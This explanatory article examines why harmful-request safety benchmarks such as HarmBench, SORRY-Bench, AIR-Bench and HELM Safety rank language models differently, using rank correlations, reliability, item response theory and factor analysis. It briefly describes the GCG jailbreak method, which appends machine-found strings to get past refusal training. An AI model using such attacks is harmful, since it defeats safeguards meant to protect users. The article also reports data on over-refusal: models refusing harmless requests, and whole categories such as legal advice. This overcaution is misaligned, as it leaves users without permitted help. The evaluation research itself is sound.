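# Disagreement among harmful-request benchmarks in ranking model safety

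## What do harmful-request benchmarks contain, and how do they produce a ranking?

A harmful-request benchmark consists of a fixed set of requests that a safe language model should refuse and a rule for scoring the replies. Researchers give the same requests to many models and rank the models by score, and people who choose or grade models treat the result as a safety ranking. However, the same model can rank near the top on one benchmark and much lower on another.

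In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took scores for six models from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. The models ranked differently on different sets of prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Anthropic Red Team and XSTest but fourth on HarmBench, where it scored 0.65 against 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second on HarmBench and fifth on XSTest. The XSTest ranking means little, since all six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and a difference of 0.01 can move a model two or three places. HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, so that ranking reflects large differences in how the models behaved.

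### The four parts of a benchmark

Every harmful-request benchmark has a set of prompts, a way of delivering them to the model, a judge, and a rule for averaging the results. An item is one prompt and the score for the model's reply to it. The judge is a program that labels each reply safe or unsafe. It may be a string match that looks for apologetic phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a general language model that follows a written rubric.

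*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) illustrates HarmBench with a request for an email that persuades a named person to click a link. The benchmark stores this request as a line of text.

The tester then sends the request to the model, either as written or wrapped in an attack, which rewrites or extends the prompt to get past the model's training to refuse. One well-known attack, GCG, runs an automated search for a string of characters that is meaningless to people but makes the model more likely to comply, and adds that string to the request. The tester also chooses whether to include a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), how much randomness to allow in the model's choice of words, and how long the reply may run. Few leaderboard readers look at these settings. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has the model always pick the most likely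 next token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the reply after 512 tokens.

HarmBench's judge scores a reply 1 if it carries out the request or clearly tries to, and 0 otherwise, so a clumsy version of the email counts as much as a skilful one. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its competence.

The last step turns many such labels into one number. For a requested behaviour y, a model f and an attack method g that produces N versions of the prompt, x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

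ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where c is the judge's 1 or 0. This is simply the share of attempts that worked. Mazeika and colleagues rank models by the average of this rate.

HELM Safety instead computes a score for each of five sets of prompts and then takes the plain mean of the five. The current version has 400 HarmBench items, so our email accounts for 1/2000 of a model's final score. An item from the smallest set, which has 100 prompts, accounts for 1/500. It counts four times as much only because its set is smaller.

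A model's rank also depends on the panel, the group of models being compared. Third place among 22 models means something different from third place among 56, and two benchmarks' rankings can be compared only on models tested on both. The overlap is often small. HarmBench was released with results for 33 models and SORRY-Bench with results for 56, and many of the models differed. HELM Safety is easier to compare with another benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, because its developers deliberately started with the 24 models then on the AIR-Bench leaderboard.

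### What the main sets contain

HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 110 involve images. Most comparisons use the other 400, which are text behaviours. To create them, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then wrote by hand requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. The requests fall into seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation.

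Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are "standard" requests, which are short, self-contained and modelled on older collections such as AdvBench. Another 100 are "contextual" and come with a supporting passage, such as a profile of an invented person for the model to target. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text. The team included contextual requests because a search engine could satisfy many of the older ones. One researcher tried 20 requests from each collection on Google and found answers to half of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual sample. The team also removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

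Two details of HarmBench matter for rankings. A separate judge scores the copyright items by comparing digital fingerprints of the text. It counts a failure only if the protected passage appears, so a model too small to have memorised the book passes. HarmBench also divides its behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning a defence on the test set, but the whole set is public, so compliance depends on developers' honesty.

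Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to address the uneven coverage of earlier datasets. They sorted the prompts of ten such datasets into a single scheme and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, nearly three times as common as self-harm. An average score over such a collection mostly reflects performance on the most common subjects. Their own set has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and only 26 are identical to requests in the earlier datasets.

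Weighting every category equally also causes a problem, because reasonable developers disagree about some of the 44. Five categories cover advice that a model may be unqualified to give, such as legal advice. Most of the 56 models answered the legal questions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in all five categories. Xie and colleagues intend users to select the categories they care about, but the headline ranking averages over all of them, so a model ranks lower if its developer allows it to give legal advice.

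All 440 base requests are plain instructions. The benchmark also rewrites each one in 20 ways, in slang, as a question, with persuasive framing, in cipher or in other languages, producing 8,800 more prompts. Xie and colleagues ran these on only eight models, so the published ranking of 56 models uses only the plain versions. Their judge is Mistral 7B, a small open model that they fine-tuned on human labels. Each model's score is its fulfilment rate, the share of requests it helps with.

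*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its 314 narrow risk categories, grouped under 45 broader ones, from eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) drafted the prompts and people edited them, usually over two or three rounds. GPT-4o then rewrote prompts in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, and people revised these versions too, which increased the set from 1,873 base prompts to 5,694. The rewritten prompts count toward the main score, unlike those in SORRY-Bench.

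The benchmark built from laws and policies covers subjects that the other sets hardly touch. When Zeng and colleagues mapped HarmBench onto their 45 broader categories, it covered 12. It lacks, for example, unfair market practices and automated decisions about people, such as whether an applicant should get a loan. Requests for such decisions look like ordinary office work, and models tend to treat them that way. Of the 22 models in the paper, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had the highest overall refusal rate, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct had the lowest, at 15%. Yet the Claude 3 models refused fewer than one in five requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance.

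HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is a collection of five existing benchmarks, including HarmBench. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms, which Kaiyom and colleagues include as a low bar that any safe model should clear. Anthropic Red Team consists of prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI system into harmful replies. XSTest has 450 prompts and tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process. XSTest mixes such questions with similar but unsafe ones, so a model that refuses everything does badly.

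The fifth part, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and contains no harmful requests. Each question describes a short scene and asks which of two people did something, and a stereotype would lead the model away from the correct answer. The program only checks which option the model chose, so BBQ needs no judge. A fifth of the HELM Safety average therefore measures social bias rather than refusal, and another fifth, XSTest, partly rewards a model for answering.

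| Benchmark | Prompts | Where they come from | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 text behaviours in 7 categories | Written by hand, guided by four companies' policies | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task; fingerprint matching for copyright | Attack success rate (lower is safer) |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 in 44 equal categories, plus 8,800 rewritten | Ten earlier datasets and new requests | Mistral 7B, trained for the task | Fulfilment rate (lower is safer) |
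| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 in 314 categories | Drafted by models and edited by people, from laws and company policies | GPT-4o, with instructions for each category | Refusal rate (higher is safer) |
| HELM Safety | Five sets, including HarmBench | Existing benchmarks | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B; answer matching for BBQ | Mean of the five set scores (higher is safer) |

The scores in the last column differ in direction and also in what they count as a refusal. A model may answer a harmful request with rambling text that neither helps nor declines. Xie and colleagues count any reply without useful content as a refusal, so SORRY-Bench scores the ramble as safe. Zeng and colleagues give 0 for helping with the request, 1 for refusing, and 0.5 for a reply that is ambiguous or avoids the request without refusing it. Their refusal rate counts only the 1s. The same ramble therefore improves the model's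 standing on SORRY-Bench and lowers it on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, even though one published rate looks like 100% minus the other.

### One name, two tests

The counts in the table come from the papers, and the versions in circulation do not always match them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench*, part of a catalogue of benchmark results broken down by item, lists 450 requests. The current paper has 440, a difference the size of one category. Kaiyom and colleagues announced HELM Safety with 38,961 Anthropic Red Team attacks and 321 HarmBench prompts. For version 1.17.0 of that leaderboard, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995 items and its *HarmBench* lists 400.

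Among HELM's versions of these benchmarks, HarmBench differs most from the original. Mazeika and colleagues tested text behaviours with 16 methods, of which one is the direct request and 15 are attacks. HELM uses only the direct request. The original grades replies with a Llama 2 classifier trained for the purpose, which answers yes or no. HELM instead averages the scores that two general models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, give each reply. (Those two models are the graders in the first release; Stanford AIMS Lab describes the grader in version 1.17.0 as HELM's "own safety classifier".) HELM's version therefore measures whether a model refuses a harmful request made openly, while the original measures how well refusals hold up under attack.

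A model can refuse plain harmful requests reliably and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Kaiyom and colleagues scored nine models on the plain HarmBench prompts and again on the same prompts with GCG attack strings added. Scores were on average 25.9% worse under attack, but the losses varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on both lists. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place (0.898) to sixth (0.602), while the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from sixth (0.727) to third (0.630). Nine models and a single attack are weak evidence for any general claim about how much the way a request is delivered changes rankings, but they do show that a HarmBench score has no clear meaning unless the reader knows which version of the benchmark was used.

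HELM Safety made similar changes to its other benchmarks. The Anthropic Red Team conversations come from people who attacked 12 configurations of Anthropic's own models and could adjust to the responses. HELM sends their words as fixed prompts to other models, which is probably an easier test. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, the original study ran each model under two system-prompt conditions, whereas HELM uses no system prompt. The original XSTest labels use a four-level scale and come from two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*. These differences don't make HELM's versions wrong, since a leaderboard that covers 81 models needs uniform conditions and cheap grading. But HELM's scores are not interchangeable with those from the original papers, even where the prompts are the same.

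### Who uses the scores

Developers have been slow to report results on common safety tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey by Röttger and co-authors that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Companies that did publish results tended to use narrow, idiosyncratic selections of benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but responsible AI benchmarking, though growing, still lags behind the development and deployment of new systems. Anyone who wants to compare companies on the same safety test therefore has to rely on outside leaderboards.

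The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) graded eight companies, and its evidence included HELM Safety scores for one model per company. HELM had not yet tested the models chosen from Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so those two companies had no HELM Safety score.

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Its indicators still include HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, which are in a domain called Current Harms with two other groups of benchmarks and five indicators on matters such as privacy and military use. In its feedback to companies, the Institute used the benchmark results, advising Mistral, which finished last overall, to improve its weak performance and crediting Alibaba Cloud with doing better than expected.

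The Institute calls benchmark performance "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". It is hard to tell how much the scores count toward the Index, because outside experts read the evidence for each domain and give it a letter grade, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The Institute averages these grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A company that drops several places on HELM Safety therefore cannot work out how much that affected its Index grade.

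## How is agreement between two safety rankings measured?

To compare two benchmarks, researchers take the models tested on both, rank them by each benchmark's scores, and calculate a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For unrelated orders, it averages 0. Because rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, it works for harmful-request benchmarks, which use different scales. Researchers first have to reverse the scores of any benchmark on which lower is safer, such as SORRY-Bench.

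### Tau, rho and W

Kendall's tau (τ) looks at the models two at a time. A pair of models is concordant if both benchmarks put the same one ahead, and discordant if each puts a different one ahead. For n models with C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model evaluation, points out that without ties tau is twice the share of concordant pairs, minus 1. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the benchmarks agree on three pairs out of four.

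Safety scores often tie, and a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The usual remedy is tau-b, which *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) uses to compare language-model benchmarks because it copes well with few data points:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

Here T₁ is the number of pairs that tie only on the first benchmark and T₂ the number that tie only on the second.

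Spearman's rho (ρ) uses the distance each model moves. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho is calculated from the squared difference between each model's two ranks, so a model that moves four places counts sixteen times as much as a model that moves one. This formula is exact only without ties. With ties, statistical software gives the tied models their average rank and calculates an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Rho is usually further from zero than Kendall's tau on the same data, so a rho of 0.6 in one paper and a tau of 0.6 in another do not indicate the same level of agreement.

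Kendall's W covers more than two benchmarks at once. Add up each model's ranks across all m benchmarks to get Rᵢ, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, because the rank sums are then as far apart as possible. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, corrects W for ties by subtracting m Σ(t³ − t) from the denominator, where t is the number of models in each tied group.

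W is easy to misread because random rankings give a W of about 1/m, where m is the number of benchmarks, rather than 0. That is 0.5 for two benchmarks and 0.25 for four. The reason is that, without ties, the average rho over all pairs of benchmarks equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), and random rankings have an average rho of about 0. With two benchmarks, W = 0 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other, but *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gives the common interpretation that the rankings are "essentially random". *GYROval* avoids this problem by reporting the mean and 95th percentile of W across 20,000 sets of random rankings, for comparison with the observed W.

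### An example with six models

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of six models gives HELM Safety v1.16.0 scores to two decimal places. The table leaves out BBQ, the test of social bias.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
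| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The rows follow the HarmBench order. Six models make 15 pairs, and 13 of them are in the same order on SimpleSafetyTests as on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 swap places, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tie at 1.00. Tau-b is therefore (13 − 1)/√(14 × 15), or 0.83. The next table gives the same calculation for each set. The counts and correlations are calculated from the rounded scores and are not figures from the Institute.

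| Compared with HarmBench | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | Tau-b | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| XSTest | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

HarmBench appears to agree closely with SimpleSafetyTests, moderately with Anthropic Red Team and not at all with XSTest, which also scores models on harmless questions. For the four sets together, W is 0.53 after correcting for ties, about twice the 0.25 expected from random rankings. This is equivalent to an average rho of about 0.37, but the pairs vary widely. The correlation is 0.69 between Anthropic Red Team and XSTest and −0.34 between SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest.

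A single model can change these numbers substantially. All three discordant pairs between HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removing that model raises tau-b from 0.50 to 0.89.

### Small panels and similar models

A significance test estimates how often two unrelated rankings would agree this well by chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall’s Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*, six models without ties need a tau of at least 0.867 to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows only one discordant pair out of 15. By this standard, none of the three correlations with HarmBench is significant, including the 0.83. The threshold falls to 0.511 with ten models and 0.390 with fifteen.

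Rounding makes the result still less certain because it can create a tie between models with slightly different scores, though it cannot reverse their order. Suppose GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in the third decimal on SimpleSafetyTests. If GPT-5 is ahead, tau is 13/15, or 0.87, and passes the test. If Claude is ahead, tau is 11/15, or 0.73, and fails. On XSTest, three models tie at 0.97, so tau could be anywhere between −0.20 and 0.20.

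The choice of measure can change the verdict too. For rho, the threshold in the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* is 0.886 for six models. The rho of 0.93 between HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests passes, although the tau-b for the same scores fails. (Both thresholds assume no ties, so they are only approximate here.)

Adding models to a panel makes the rank correlation more precise, but slowly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and co-authors to use at least ten models with a range of performance levels, since correlations from smaller panels depend heavily on which models they include. The paper tests fifteen models and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. The usual formula for rho, 1/√(n − 1), gives a standard error of 0.45 for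 six models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks with 7 models and +0.02 with 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Adding models that closely resemble those already in the panel helps less, because a benchmark can easily put two nearly equal models in the wrong order. *STRABLE* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for tabular data, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size. Disagreement shrinks exponentially as both benchmarks grow, and when they are large, the rate depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

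In the six-model table, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team both put Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 below the other four models, and pairs that match one of these two with one of the four supply 8 of the 10 concordant pairs. If a researcher had tested only the other four, tau-b would have been −0.18 instead of 0.50. A comparison limited to leading models therefore tends to find less agreement than one that includes weak models, even if the benchmarks are the same, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Including a few very unsafe models can make two benchmarks look interchangeable even when they disagree about every model a buyer would consider.

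### How noise lowers a correlation

Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same attribute will still disagree somewhat, because each score contains some luck. Statisticians describe the amount of luck by a score's reliability, which is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. A reliability of 1 means no noise. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relationship, which goes back to Spearman:

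observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

This is the attenuation formula. It applies strictly to ordinary correlations between scores, but it is a reasonable guide for rank correlations.

The formula also shows why reliability falls when models are similar. The real differences between their scores shrink, but the noise stays about the same because it depends mainly on the number of items and how often the model passes them. A rough calculation on the six models, treating every item as an independent pass or fail, gives HarmBench a reliability of about 0.99. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.23 across the models, compared with noise of about 0.02. XSTest has less noise, about 0.008, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.013, so its reliability is about 0.62.

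With those two reliabilities, a perfect true correlation would be measured as about 0.78. The measured correlation between the HarmBench and XSTest scores is 0.08. Noise from the limited number of items therefore probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though with six models the gap is only suggestive evidence.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but that estimate can be far off. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* tested this correction in a simulation where the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. It is safer to use the formula to calculate a ceiling, which is the correlation that two benchmarks should reach if they measure the same thing, and then check how far below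 it the observed correlation is.

### Could the choice of items explain the disagreement?

If HarmBench had used a different 400 requests in the same style, some models would have changed places. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence of how many in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, although their aim was to make testing more efficient. They took item-by-item results from HELM Safety, covering 77 models on three sets of prompts and 82 on AIR-Bench 2024, and counted a reply as safe only if the judge gave it the highest safety category. They drew small random subsets of items and compared the ranking from each subset with the ranking from the whole benchmark. Each comparison used ten models held out from the rest, and the results are averages over 70 to 100 random choices of those ten.

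| Benchmark | Items drawn at random | Share of the benchmark | Rho with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 4% | 0.92 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.7% | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 5% | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.75 |

Seventeen HarmBench requests rank ten models in nearly the same order as all 400 do. Fifty-one Anthropic Red Team prompts are much worse at matching the ranking from their full set, probably because 67 of the 77 models score above 0.95 on that set, so a random sample contains mostly prompts that nearly every model handles safely. On AIR-Bench, no model scores above 0.95.

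These correlations are slightly inflated because each subset is part of the benchmark it is compared with. If a model happens to do unusually well on some of the drawn items, its score rises on both the subset and the full benchmark. The overlap is negligible for 38 items out of 5,694 but matters for 20 out of 100. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which studies whether benchmarks measure what users want, addresses this by also drawing two independent subsamples from the same benchmark and calculating tau between them.

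It is possible to allow for the overlap with some arithmetic. Let s be the noise variance of a single item divided by the variance of the models' true scores. If all items are equally informative, the correlation r between k items and the full set of N satisfies

r² = (1 + s/N) / (1 + s/k)

and the reliability of the full benchmark is 1/(1 + s/N). The results in the table then imply reliabilities of above 0.99 for AIR-Bench, about 0.99 for HarmBench, 0.97 for Anthropic Red Team and 0.81 for SimpleSafetyTests. These are estimates, since the items are not equally informative and the formula is for ordinary correlations. However, the HarmBench figure matches the rough calculation from the six-model table.

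If HarmBench and AIR-Bench measured the same attribute, their rankings of a varied panel of models should correlate at nearly 1. Item sampling alone could not lower the correlation to 0.7 or 0.8, except by chance in a small panel. For HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, the ceiling is about 0.89, so the number of items explains somewhat more of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also concluded that item sampling was unlikely to explain why agent-safety benchmarks rank models differently. They split each benchmark's items in half at random and correlated the two halves. After they adjusted for full length, the correlations were at least 0.96 for the three benchmarks they compared on 18 models.

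The items also differ greatly in how much they contribute to a ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted an item response theory (IRT) model, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the underlying safety of each model:

P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's underlying safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. On AIR-Bench, most items discriminate weakly and a small number discriminate very well. Rankings based on six items chosen to suit each model had an agreement of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. An AIR-Bench ranking therefore depends largely on a small share of its 5,694 prompts. Which prompts these are depends on the panel of models, because the estimates of difficulty and discrimination apply only to the models used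 to fit them.

A subset can correlate highly with its full benchmark even when there are errors that affect every item. In Spagliardi and colleagues' analysis, the subsets and the full sets share replies, a judge and a style of prompt. If the judge consistently misreads one model's answers, that model will be in the wrong place in both rankings, and the correlation will still be high.

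## How far do the benchmarks agree when they test the same models?

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in much the same order, but the rankings from many other safety benchmarks differ. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 chat models. Across the 134 models with complete scores, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, while the average correlation over all pairs of the eight benchmarks is 0.10.

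That average is low partly because some of the eight benchmarks do not test refusal of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models score higher when they answer them. TruthfulQA consists of questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods. The last column of the table shows each benchmark's group in the study's analysis.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items used | Group |
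|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
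| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | BLEURT-20, a trained text-similarity scorer | 817 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String match | 200 | Contextual harm |

### From replies to abilities

The team collected one reply from each model to each request and scored it 1 or 0, using the judge each benchmark's creators prescribe. A score of 1 marks the desired behavior, which is usually refusing on the harmful-request sets and answering on OR-Bench-Hard. The team dropped items on which every model got the same score, since these cannot separate models.

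Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then fitted the same IRT model as Spagliardi and colleagues. It gives the probability that a language model passes an item, based on the language model's ability and the item's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a). If b = 0, a language model with an ability of 0 has an even chance of passing. If a = 2, one with an ability of 1 passes that item 88% of the time and one with an ability of −1 passes it 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single reply is much weaker evidence of which language model is safer.

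Nobody knows a, b or θ in advance. The software first finds the difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table of replies, on the assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then holds those values fixed and finds the most probable ability for each model. If x is the model's score on an item, this is the θ that solves

Σ a(x − P) = θ

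where the sum runs over all the items in one benchmark. The difference x − P is the gap between the score the model got and the score expected of it, and each gap counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Two models that refuse the same number of HarmBench requests can therefore have different abilities, if one of them fails on items that separate models more sharply. The θ on the right comes from the bell-curve assumption, which pulls every estimate slightly toward the average.

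With thousands of items and fewer than 200 models, each item's discrimination is hard to estimate. An item that happened to split the models perfectly would get an infinite value. To test how serious this was, the team divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured those items' discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the items kept only 38% of their discrimination. After the team added assumptions that make extreme values unlikely, the items kept 76%.

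Fitting each benchmark separately gives each model eight abilities, one per benchmark. The study's correlations are Pearson correlations between these abilities, so they will differ a little from correlations between published leaderboard scores.

### How close is 0.89?

If abilities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.89 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.70. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would then put about 85% of the 8,911 pairs of models in the same order and the other 1,300 or so in opposite orders. A model far ahead on one benchmark is very likely to be ahead on the other, but models with similar scores on one are often ranked in the opposite order on the other.

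Individual models can move several places even at this level of agreement. In a smaller comparison, *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranks 20 models on existing safety tests, which use fixed prompts, and on a benchmark that generates its prompts. The two rankings put 82% of the 190 pairs of models in the same order (tau = 0.65), but the average model moved 2.65 places. GPT-4o fell from 3rd to 10th, and Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, rose from 12th to 5th.

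HarmBench and SORRY-Bench don't agree perfectly, and chance in the selection of items probably isn't the reason. HarmBench's results on HELM imply a reliability of about 0.99, and SORRY-Bench has more items than HarmBench in this study. The two benchmarks use different judges, which may explain some of the disagreement. Using different judges also makes their agreement more convincing, because a quirk of one judge could not have produced it.

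The study kept 296 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's usual text set, but the paper does not specify exactly which ones. Of these, 196 are "standard" requests. The other 100 match the original size of both the contextual category and the copyright category. They are probably the contextual requests, since the study scored HarmBench with a language model and the original benchmark scores copyright items by fingerprint matching. A version of HarmBench that includes the copyright items might agree less well with SORRY-Bench, since small models can pass those items without refusing.

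The choice of models probably raised the correlation as well. They range from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and a wide range tends to increase agreement. Many are also closely related, with 36 of the 192 from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral. Few are their developers' strongest models. The only Anthropic models with replies on all eight benchmarks are Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every GPT-5 model is a mini or nano version. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may agree less about the leading models that a large buyer would compare.

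### Two factors or three?

The study used factor analysis to find out how few underlying dimensions could produce the correlations among the eight benchmarks. The method treats each ability as a weighted sum:

ability on a benchmark = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + remainder

Each F is a latent factor, and each model has its own value for it. Each λ is a loading, which is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. Two benchmarks correlate when they load on the same factor, and the correlation is negative when their loadings have opposite signs.

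If safety were a single attribute, one factor would be enough. In fact, one factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. On a common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, the usual standard is 0.95. Two factors reach 0.88 and three reach 0.97, and the team chose three. (A web summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the 77% to variation "across all the items", but in the paper it refers to the eight abilities per model.)

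The first factor, which the team called refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* found the same pattern with its own prompts, where safety scores and over-refusal rates correlate at rho = 0.84.

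TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52 and make up the truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with the refusal strictness factor (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58 and make up the contextual harm factor, which correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual replies and tested how well each predicted the replies of language models left out of the fit. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well predictions match the data, improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. Under a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, the two-dimensional model scored best. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

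They also warn that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together. "Contextual harm" is an odd name for what a health benchmark shares with AdvBench, a list of short requests without context. Do-Not-Answer, a harmful-request benchmark, groups with a test of truthfulness and not with HarmBench. Each of these factors depends on just two benchmarks, and therefore mostly on a single moderate correlation. Researchers generally want at least three tests per factor.

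### The groups match the types of judge

AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the study scored by string match. If a model refuses in unusual words, a string match can miss the refusal on both, which could make their scores correlate even if their content had nothing in common. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

Benchmarks within each of the other groups also share a type of judge. All four in the refusal-strictness group use language models as judges. The two in the truthfulness group use specialised scoring programs (a classifier for Do-Not-Answer and BLEURT-20 for TruthfulQA). The correlations alone therefore cannot show whether the benchmarks group by content or by scoring method.

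The benchmarks' content explains their differences in refusal strictness better than their scoring methods do. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely despite using different judges, and OR-Bench-Hard is at the opposite end, as expected of a benchmark that measures over-refusal. For AdvBench, the scoring method seems a more likely cause. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests on AdvBench and similar collections, so AdvBench should group with HarmBench if content were the cause.

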